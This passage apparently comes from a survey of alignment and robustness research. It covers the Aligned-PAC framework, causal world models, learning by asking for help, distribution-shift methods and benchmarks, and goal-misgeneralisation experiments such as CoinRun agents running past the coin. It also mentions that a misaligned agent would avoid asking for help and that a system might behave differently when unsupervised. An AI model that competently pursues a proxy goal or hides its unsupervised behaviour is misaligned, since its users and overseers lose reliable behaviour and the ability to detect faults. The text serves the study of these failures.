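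An owner wants many things that the coffee task does not measure, such as keeping the vase intact. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes treating these wants as data. Ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning concerns whether a model that does well on a sample of examples will also do well on new ones. The paper's framework, Aligned-PAC, adds a sample of requirements. The learner sees some of the things people want from a system, and the framework concerns whether the learned model also satisfies the requirements the learner has not seen.

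A requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss ℓ measures one kind of failure, the distribution D supplies the situations in which to measure it, and the threshold τ is the largest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, ℓ might record collisions, D might consist of hazardous situations, and τ might be one collision in 10,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call these triples "proxies", which has nothing to do with an agent's proxy goal. If 𝒯 is a population of requirements, the aim is to find a model h that minimises

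P[average loss of h on D > τ], for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from 𝒯.

This is the probability that the model violates a fresh requirement.

The thresholds stop a model from making up for one failure with success elsewhere. A driving model trained to imitate people can lower its average loss by predicting their steering slightly better on wide, empty roads, even if it has a 50% chance of hitting a rare obstacle. Under Aligned-PAC, further improvement in steering doesn't count once the car meets the steering requirement. Hazards also have their own distribution, so they can be given substantial weight even if they are rare in traffic.

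To measure generalisation, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a smoother score than pass or fail. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. A model's violation of a requirement is the amount by which its average loss exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. Let R be the average squared violation over the population, and R_train the same average over the training requirements. The misalignment gap is

G = R − R_train.

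A large positive gap means that the model performs much worse in general than it did in training. A small gap is reassuring only if R_train is also small, because a model could perform equally badly on both sets.

Their Theorem 1 gives the number of tests needed to estimate the gap. An evaluator takes a finished model, draws N fresh requirements from 𝒯 and draws N times from the training requirements. The evaluator then tests the model on k new examples for each draw and subtracts one average from the other. The estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

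N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, ln(80) is about 4.38, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The evaluator needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. The theorem places no limit on the model's size or complexity, which is unusual and valuable in a result that applies to neural networks. But the model must stay fixed. If developers change it in response to the test, they need fresh draws for the next test.

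An error of 0.1 can hide large violations. If a model violates no training requirement and its estimated gap is zero, R could still be as high as 0.1, and because R averages squares, the model could exceed every fresh threshold by 0.3. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient estimator, which makes many rough checks and a few precise ones. The number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no estimator can improve on that rate in general.

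They also give a more practical test. The evaluator draws 60 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss on every requirement is within the threshold. A model that violates more than 10% of the population's requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test needs only 2,100 examples, but it may by chance reject a model whose true average loss is exactly at the thresholds.

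The paper also contains an optimisation result, "proxy-boosting", for satisfying the training requirements. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, tests it on fresh examples, and gives more weight to the requirements it did badly on. Minimax regret training for agents similarly focuses on the situations where the agent falls furthest short. The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each use. The method adapts an algorithm from fair classification and is closely related to work on learning from several distributions at once, so it is an example of methods moving between the fields.

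The result depends on two assumptions. Some model must satisfy almost every requirement with a margin of γ, and each training run must come within ξ < γ of the best possible weighted loss. If ρ = γ − ξ, then 32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ² training runs are enough to satisfy all n training requirements with probability 1 − δ. For 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, that is 24,355 runs. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The guarantee covers only the average over the random choice of model, so individual models may violate a requirement. It also doesn't cover unseen requirements. The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many training requirements a learner needs before it generalises to others.

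### Where the requirements come from

The guarantees assume that evaluators can draw requirements independently from a population that represents what people want. No such population exists ready-made, so somebody has to write the requirements or build a program that generates them. The theorems then apply to whatever that source produces. If it never produces a requirement about vases, a robot can pass any number of tests and still break vases. If one requirement in 100,000 concerns vases, 3,506 draws have about a 3% chance of including one.

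The independence assumption is also easy to violate. Suppose a team reaches 3,506 requirements by writing 50 templates and generating about 70 variants of each. If a model treats all variants of a template alike, the team has effectively tested only 50 cases. For 50 independent draws, the formula in Theorem 1 gives an error of about 0.84, when the largest possible gap is 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that near-duplicates can leave important aspects of a task unspecified. They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but recognise that it might share blind spots with the model it is testing. A generator that searches for the model's weaknesses would probably find more of them, but its draws would no longer be independent samples from a fixed population.

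Aligned-PAC therefore still faces distribution shift, but between populations of requirements. The evaluator's population of requirements is the source, and the population that will matter in use is the target. The two can differ because people's needs change, and so do the places where they use a system. Nothing in the sample shows how far they differ, just as unlabelled photographs could not reveal λ. The framework is still useful, because a list of specific requirements is easier to inspect and extend than a single reward function, and developers can hold some of them back for testing. But a claim that a system is aligned would need separate evidence that the list is a good one.

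### What a robust agent must have learned

A different kind of theorem shows what an agent must know if it copes with shift. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the world with a causal model, which specifies how variables affect one another and therefore what happens when someone intervenes on one of them. A shift is an intervention, such as forcing a variable to a value or adding noise to it. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on that decision and on the world. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility it achieves.

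The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, as in labelling a photograph. The best decision must depend on the distribution of the environment's variables, or the agent would have no need to adapt. The agent must also have low regret under every mixture of the permitted interventions on every variable in the environment, though it may be told which shift has occurred. Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, an observer who knows the utility function can use the agent's decisions alone to recover an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as regret does.

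The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a diagnostic system scores a point for each patient it correctly labels "ill" or "healthy". Patients on ward A have received a drug that leaves an unknown share q of them ill, and everyone on ward B is healthy. The system's only information about a patient is the probability p, set by an observer, that the patient comes from ward A rather than ward B. As the observer raises p, an optimal system switches from "healthy" to "ill" when pq passes one half. If it switches at p = 0.625, then q must be 0.8, so the observer has learned the drug's effect from the system's answers.

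This result also limits what a system can learn from training data. If illness (the label) causes fever (the feature), a drug that lowers the fever leaves the illness in place. If the feature caused the label instead, changing the feature would change the label. Ordinary observations of both variables generally do not reveal which causes which, so training on them alone cannot produce a system that adapts to every such intervention.

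The theorem's assumptions are demanding, since no known agent has low regret under every possible intervention. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to reveal less complete models. Their experiments used small simulated environments with two binary variables. The theorem also excludes agents, such as robots, whose actions change the world that they are rewarded for, and most agents of interest to safety researchers are of this kind. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, shows that it does, "even under mediation". Recovering a model from an agent's decisions also does not show that the agent's network contains a separate, readable component that represents the model.

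The theorem assumes a fixed, known utility function and excludes shifts that change it, so it does not show that a robust agent has the right goal. An agent that robustly pursued a proxy goal would also need a causal model of the variables relevant to that proxy. Richens and Everitt prove the converse as well: an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility defined over the same variables. The knowledge that lets an agent pursue the intended goal in new conditions would therefore let it pursue a wrong one just as well. These results support the part of goal misgeneralisation that concerns competence, but they give no reason to expect the goal itself to persist under a shift.

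### Asking for help

If the data don't determine what people want, an agent could ask them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when asking is enough to prevent irreparable harm. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do with that input. The agent cannot ask about other inputs or about how dangerous an action is, and it never observes its payoffs. The payoff in a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

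Standard theory for learners that act as they learn requires only that average regret per round go to zero. This is too weak when a single error can be catastrophic. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. It also cannot learn by trial and error, because it cannot recover from some errors. Plaut illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, where one leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. No algorithm can tell in advance which is which.

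A mentor's answer about one input helps with others only if the inputs are similar in relevant ways. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalisation": using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Even so, they prove that an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. In the proof, they divide the inputs into many small sections and set the safe action separately in each. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections have no query, and the agent has to guess there. If L is 1, each wrong guess adds only a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. Over a million rounds, though, the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, which reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly 1 in 77,000.

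The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for standard online learning. One version also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated in any small region. The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method that tracks which policies have matched the mentor so far. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor took the same action in a past query on a similar input, and if not, it queries the mentor. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and querying on unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a query go to zero.

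Both bounds shrink more slowly when the input has more dimensions. For n dimensions and T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the query rate as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million rounds, the query bound is 10% for one dimension but 72% for ten, and with ten dimensions it takes 10⁴² rounds to reach 10%. An agent might ask less often than these upper limits allow, but for inputs with as many dimensions as camera images, the theorem guarantees almost no independence in any realistic time.

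The measure of distance matters as much. If distance means difference in pixels, a counter with a vase on it may be very close to an empty one, because the vase may change only a few pixels of what the coffee robot sees. Copying the mentor's action from the empty counter may then break the vase. In that case, local generalisation can hold only with a very large L, which weakens the regret bound in proportion. The robot needs a measure under which a vase is a large change, but Plaut acknowledges that computing such distances perfectly is unrealistic. He reports an extension to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings, though it guarantees only that average regret goes to zero. A second extension replaces the mentor with a safe fallback action, under stronger assumptions about how inputs arise.

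Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help, and presents the approach as part of training an agent that is uncertain about its objective and so has a reason to ask, rather than as a way to catch one that is already misaligned. The proof doesn't assume the agent has such a reason, because the algorithm asks whenever its rule requires it. But a neural network trained to ask for help would have to learn that rule from examples, and could fail to apply it in the unfamiliar situations the rule was meant for.

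## Benchmark comparisons of methods built for shift

Guarantees about shift depend on assumptions that developers can rarely check, so researchers also compare methods directly. They train models with different methods on the same data and measure accuracy on data from other sources. Many of these comparisons include three methods that change the training objective: invariant risk minimisation (IRM), risk extrapolation (V-REx) and group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). All three need labels for the environment or group of each training example, which ordinary training does not use.

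### Three training objectives

IRM splits a model into a function Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues minimise the total loss over the training environments, on the condition that a single w be the best classifier for those features in every environment. Checking this condition exactly would require a separate search in each environment at every step of training. Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

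Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + c · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and c sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making the model uniformly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

In the cow and camel example, a model that uses only the background, fitted to an equal mix of the two training environments, gives log-odds of 1.95 to the label that the background indicates. This is too low for the first environment, where the background is right 95% of the time, and too high for the second, where it is right 80% of the time. The derivatives are −0.15 and 0.15, so the model incurs a penalty. A model that uses only shape, with log-odds of 2.20, has the right confidence in both environments, so both derivatives are zero.

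V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, also needs environment labels. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it as a variation on IRM that penalises the variance of the risks, where "risk" means average loss. The objective is

average of Rₑ + c · variance of Rₑ.

The background model's loss is 0.23 in the first environment and 0.52 in the second, so it incurs a penalty here too. The shape model's loss is 0.33 in both environments.

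However, equal losses do not always indicate a stable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while X₂ is Y plus noise with a variance of 1. Predicting Y from X₁ therefore gives squared errors of 10 and 20, while a rule that relies almost entirely on X₂ has an error slightly below 1 in both environments. V-REx would choose the rule based on X₂, which fails if something other than Y changes X₂. The exact form of IRM rules it out because the best weight on X₂ differs between the environments, at 0.91 in one and 0.95 in the other.

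Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise over models: max over groups g of R_g.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as one combination of a label and a suspect attribute, such as cows on sand. Its algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group (by more if the loss is high), and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Proxy-boosting, the method for satisfying a list of requirements, shifts weight towards failures in a similar way. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the trained model predicts without one.

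### Tests with planted correlations

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is five or above, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random. As in the case from Kamath and colleagues, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, while colour does so 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test. ERM was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given only greyscale images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% in the test.

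This was a striking success, but the problem was built to suit the method, with one simple spurious feature whose strength differed between the training environments. Kamath and colleagues later showed that IRMv1 can miss the stable feature even in very simple problems of this kind, and can then do worse than ERM. They traced the failure to the difference between the full condition on w and the practical version.

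To test Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training birds appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the suspect attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to say how two sentences are related, and the suspect attribute is the presence of words such as "never". They compared three methods: ERM, Group DRO and upweighting, which samples every group equally often.

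| Dataset | ERM: average / worst group | Upweighting: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Upweighting achieved most of that gain on the two image datasets and none of it on MultiNLI.

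Group DRO helped only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. Otherwise, a large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, and the worst group's training loss is then already close to zero. Under standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. With a strong penalty, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%. A constrained network has to make some training errors, and ERM makes them in the rare group, where they add little to the average loss.

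The choice of groups matters as much. If someone applied Group DRO to Colored MNIST with the two training environments as groups, a rule based on colour would beat one based on shape, because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in each environment and shape only 75%. If the groups were instead the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule would be wrong on every example in two of them. Group DRO therefore works best when somebody has already identified the spurious feature.

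### DomainBed and WILDS

Methods built for shift did much worse on a broader set of problems. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) built DomainBed, a common test bed of seven image datasets that each contain several environments, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They implemented nine baseline algorithms under the same conditions and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art across all the datasets. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*) likewise report that most existing algorithms do not outperform simple baselines on such benchmarks.

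Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute part of the earlier confusion to the way researchers chose between models. Every method has settings, such as the weight of a penalty, so researchers must decide which trained model to keep. Under DomainBed's three rules, they can judge models on held-out examples from the training environments, on a training environment left out of training, or on examples from the test environment. The last rule uses labels that would not be available in practice, but the other two would select the wrong model on Colored MNIST, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm without a rule for choosing models as incomplete.

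Differences between methods can also be smaller than differences between runs of the same method. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) includes a comparison on wildlife photographs from four camera sites. Average accuracy at unfamiliar sites was 50.5% for IRM, 52.4% for Group DRO, 53.0% for ERM and 54.4% for Mixup, which trains on blends of images. A second set of ERM results, which the paper marks as reproduced, averages 48.6%. Someone comparing a new method with the lower ERM figure could mistake a difference in set-up for progress.

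WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, extended the comparison to shifts that occur in real applications. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) lists medical imaging, satellite imagery and natural language among the subjects WILDS covers. Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on data from new sources than on data from familiar ones, and the methods then available for distribution shift did not close the gap. ERM's good results on DomainBed therefore showed that the alternatives were usually no better, not that ERM was robust.

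### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason for IRM's weak results. In their model, each example has a label, some stable features, and d environmental features whose relation to the label differs between environments. If the features combine linearly, IRM recovers the best stable predictor when it has more than d sufficiently varied training environments. With d or fewer, some combination of features that relies partly on environmental ones satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower loss than the stable predictor, so IRM selects it even with unlimited data from each environment.

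Suppose photographs have two environmental features, greenness and brightness, each with the same amount of random noise. Pictures of cows average 3 for greenness and 1 for brightness in one country, and 1 and 3 in another. Pictures of camels average the same numbers with a minus sign. IRM would reject either feature alone, because each predicts the animal with a different strength in the two countries. But it would accept their sum, which averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. Data from a third country, where pictures of cows average 1 for each feature, would show that the sum is unstable, because it averages only 2 for cows there. No other combination of the two features would pass in all three countries.

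A photograph's background may have hundreds of spurious features, while many datasets have only a few environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a result in which the required number of environments grows with the number of dimensions. They call it pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The two findings are compatible, since those experiments were small and the spurious feature in Colored MNIST is a single colour.

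Non-linear models can fail in a way that is harder to notice. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training environments and behaves like the ERM model everywhere else. It departs from the stable rule on a tiny share of the training data (less than 3 in 100 trillion with 1,000 environmental features and the theorem's distance parameter set to 1.5), so it scores almost perfectly on IRM's penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it matches the ERM model on nearly every input, and it can be wrong almost every time if the spurious correlation reverses there.

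This predictor is a mathematical analogue of the "saferous" rule, which is safe only while some condition from training holds. The theorem proves that the predictor exists and that the objective barely penalises it, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar methods, and note that ERM could be expected to do just as well if the training environments covered nearly all the possibilities.

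### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious features

Researchers have recently questioned the benchmarks as well as the methods. Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data tend to have higher OOD accuracy too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relation between the two on several image benchmarks, including satellite images from WILDS. Some researchers took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, in which case developers could simply aim for higher accuracy on ordinary test data.

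In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern shows a fault in the benchmarks. Suppose the background in the cow example predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in training and 92% in use. Despite this shift, a model that follows the background still beats one that follows shape, which is right 90% of the time, so the benchmark rewards reliance on the spurious feature. The ranking reverses only when the background becomes less reliable than shape. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line should not appear when those conditions hold.

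They then examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still showed the pattern. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article on the research, illustrates the danger with a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could do well on a benchmark but miss patients who have not yet been treated. The team also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments, so the problem also affects text.

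If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, ERM's success on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how it would cope with a harmful spurious correlation. But their audit does not show that IRM or Group DRO would do better on a well-designed replacement. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that methods which use environments or groups suit datasets such as Waterbirds, where the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot, and that the conditions these methods need are weaker under the subtler, many-sided shifts in DomainBed. Even on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM had only a modest advantage over ERM. Its OOD accuracy was 72% compared with ERM's 69% with 500 training examples, and 91% compared with 90% with 2,000.

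A single average can also hide a harmful correlation within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used OOD test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of their test set. The paper describes the subsets as semantically coherent, which makes it less likely that the search only picked up accidental patterns.

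*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting such failures from unlabelled data before a model is used, and finds that they fail when subgroups involve a strong spurious correlation. For subgroups defined by category alone, predicted performance correlated reasonably well with actual performance, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods are therefore least dependable for the failures that matter most here, which is to be expected because λ cannot be estimated without labels.

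### What pretraining changes

Most of the early comparisons predate the largest pretrained models. Researchers now often fine-tune a network pretrained on a huge amount of data, and *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes several shift methods built on such networks. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that pretraining improves robustness, uncertainty estimates and OOD detection.

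Some of the improvement may come from pretraining on the kinds of data that the tests treat as new. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, does well on many image tests without training for each task. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites evidence that this could reflect "domain contamination", meaning that the pretraining data included images from the test domains. A test on paintings involves little distribution shift for a model that has seen many paintings. Broad data is still a useful remedy, but success on such a test doesn't show how the model would handle something its training data lacked.

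Older methods for shift can undo the benefits of pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* reports that domain-adversarial training, which pushes a model's features towards the same distribution in every domain, left CLIP less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the method makes the network forget useful features. A gentler method improved on ordinary fine-tuning. It let the network represent differences between domains but pushed the final decision to depend less on them.

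Pretraining does not remove a spurious correlation from the data used for fine-tuning. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, and those trained with ERM still misclassified more than a third of the worst group. Those models date from 2019, and larger ones may rely less on the background. But *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses Waterbirds to evaluate a new method.

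### What a safety application would need

The most encouraging result for safety is that a few informative examples can be enough for a model to do well on a rare group. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images, yet Group DRO achieved over 91% accuracy on every group. Developers could similarly label answers by length and quality to keep a reward model from favouring long ones, but only if they already suspect that bias and have some examples in which the longer answer is worse.

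Variation in the suspect feature may not help unless it includes cases where the feature predicts the wrong label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this on Colored MNIST by adding a training environment. When colour still agreed with the label in most of the added examples, the methods still did badly where the correlation reversed. When colour usually disagreed with the label, the performance gap between environments became much smaller. In the original IRM result, by contrast, two environments with the same direction of correlation were enough. For an agent, the equivalent of the reversed colour is a situation where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions and the reward is correct.

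Some methods try to work without group labels. Just Train Twice (Liu et al.) trains a simple model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. This can work if the first model relies on the spurious feature and that feature sometimes fails to predict the label. In the coin game, however, the coin was at the end of every training level, so an agent that ran to the end made no mistakes to learn from. Group DRO would have the same problem, because the group of levels with the coin elsewhere would be empty.

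Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, cite the DomainBed result as a sign that existing methods do not solve goal misgeneralisation, and they try another approach to the coin game. Their system had to explore levels where the coin had moved, but it needed no rewards from them. In the more successful version, a person chose between two candidate goals. This requires far less labelling than Group DRO, but the method still needs access to situations that distinguish the goals and someone who knows which goal is right.

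Developers also cannot label every feature that might matter. Ten yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label produce 2,048 groups, which would leave about two images per group in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. Labels are even harder to obtain if the concern is that a system behaves differently when unsupervised. Someone would have to observe and judge the unsupervised behaviour without the system detecting it, because otherwise the examples would belong to the supervised group.

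## Experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal

Benchmarks for distribution shift mostly test classifiers, and accuracy alone doesn't show why a classifier went wrong. Experiments on agents can show whether a system still acts effectively after a shift and, if so, what goal it pursues.

### The coin game

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 levels with the coin against the right-hand wall, then tested it on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin.

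The number of coins that such an agent collects can be a misleading measure of its goal, because the coin often lies on its path. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It reached the coin in 59.1% of them, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right did so in 55.5%. The difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the coin lay behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent with one that could not see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

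They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and doing it in more levels improved it further. The original levels already varied in layout and difficulty, which taught the agent to handle new levels but gave it no evidence about which goal to pursue. As with the few photographs of waterbirds on land, a small number of examples made a large difference because they separated two features that otherwise occurred together.

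Some kinds of variation in training help less. In a maze game, an agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In the test, it ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

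Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent had not learned a single consistent goal. Its network has an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to favour the wall. Even if the critic had learned the correct goal, therefore, the actor might not have pursued it.

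### Keeping and losing competence

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of competence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The path could come from an agent heading for some goal, or from a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the system earns little reward and that its path is more probable under the goal-directed explanation.

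They checked the definition on artificial paths through a grid. The probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, as high as for paths to the true goal. It was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after the starting point had moved. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger.

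Shah and colleagues produced both a loss of competence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so competence made the outcome worse.

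One example without reinforcement learning uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which the model asked a user for two unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then calculated the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it asked redundant questions, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2, before it gave the right answer. The ten dialogues were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least once. The prompt also contained an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, which should have ruled out the redundant questions.

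### Minimax regret

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains evidence that distinguishes that goal from the intended one. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns rewards for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can collect shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered periods without monsters and learned to switch to apples.

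*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to give such situations more weight without knowing in advance what they are. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected value, the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The alternative uses regret. If V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, its regret there is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

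the shortfall from the best possible policy. Minimax regret training seeks the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. In practice, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the agent runs to the corner regardless of the cheese, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary should select those levels.

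The choice of regret over reward matters because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, no policy can get any reward. An adversary that looked for low reward would choose such levels, though the agent can learn nothing from them. Regret in these levels is zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret avoids them. The paper shows that maximising the worst-case return can produce goal misgeneralisation when the best possible return is low in some levels.

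The paper's two theorems compare the objectives when training gets only within ε of the optimum and returns lie between 0 and 1. As before, α and β are the shares of levels in training and in use that distinguish the true goal from the proxy. In those levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall short by more than C on the true goal. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the maximum expected value in training pursues the proxy optimally in use and falls short by more than βC on the true goal. By the second, every policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in use.

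Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.02 and 1% of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of levels in use distinguish the goals and C is 0.5, the policy's average shortfall in use exceeds 0.45. Under the minimax objective, an ideal policy that can observe the whole level has zero regret in every level. Any policy within 0.02 of that ideal has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. The first theorem shows only that the wrong policy can satisfy the expected-value objective, not that training will find it. The second assumes an ideal adversary, though the paper shows that the bound worsens only gradually when the adversary is imperfect.

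The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese usually lay in a corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and a misgeneralising agent collected more keys than it could use. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing levels to prevent misgeneralisation in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

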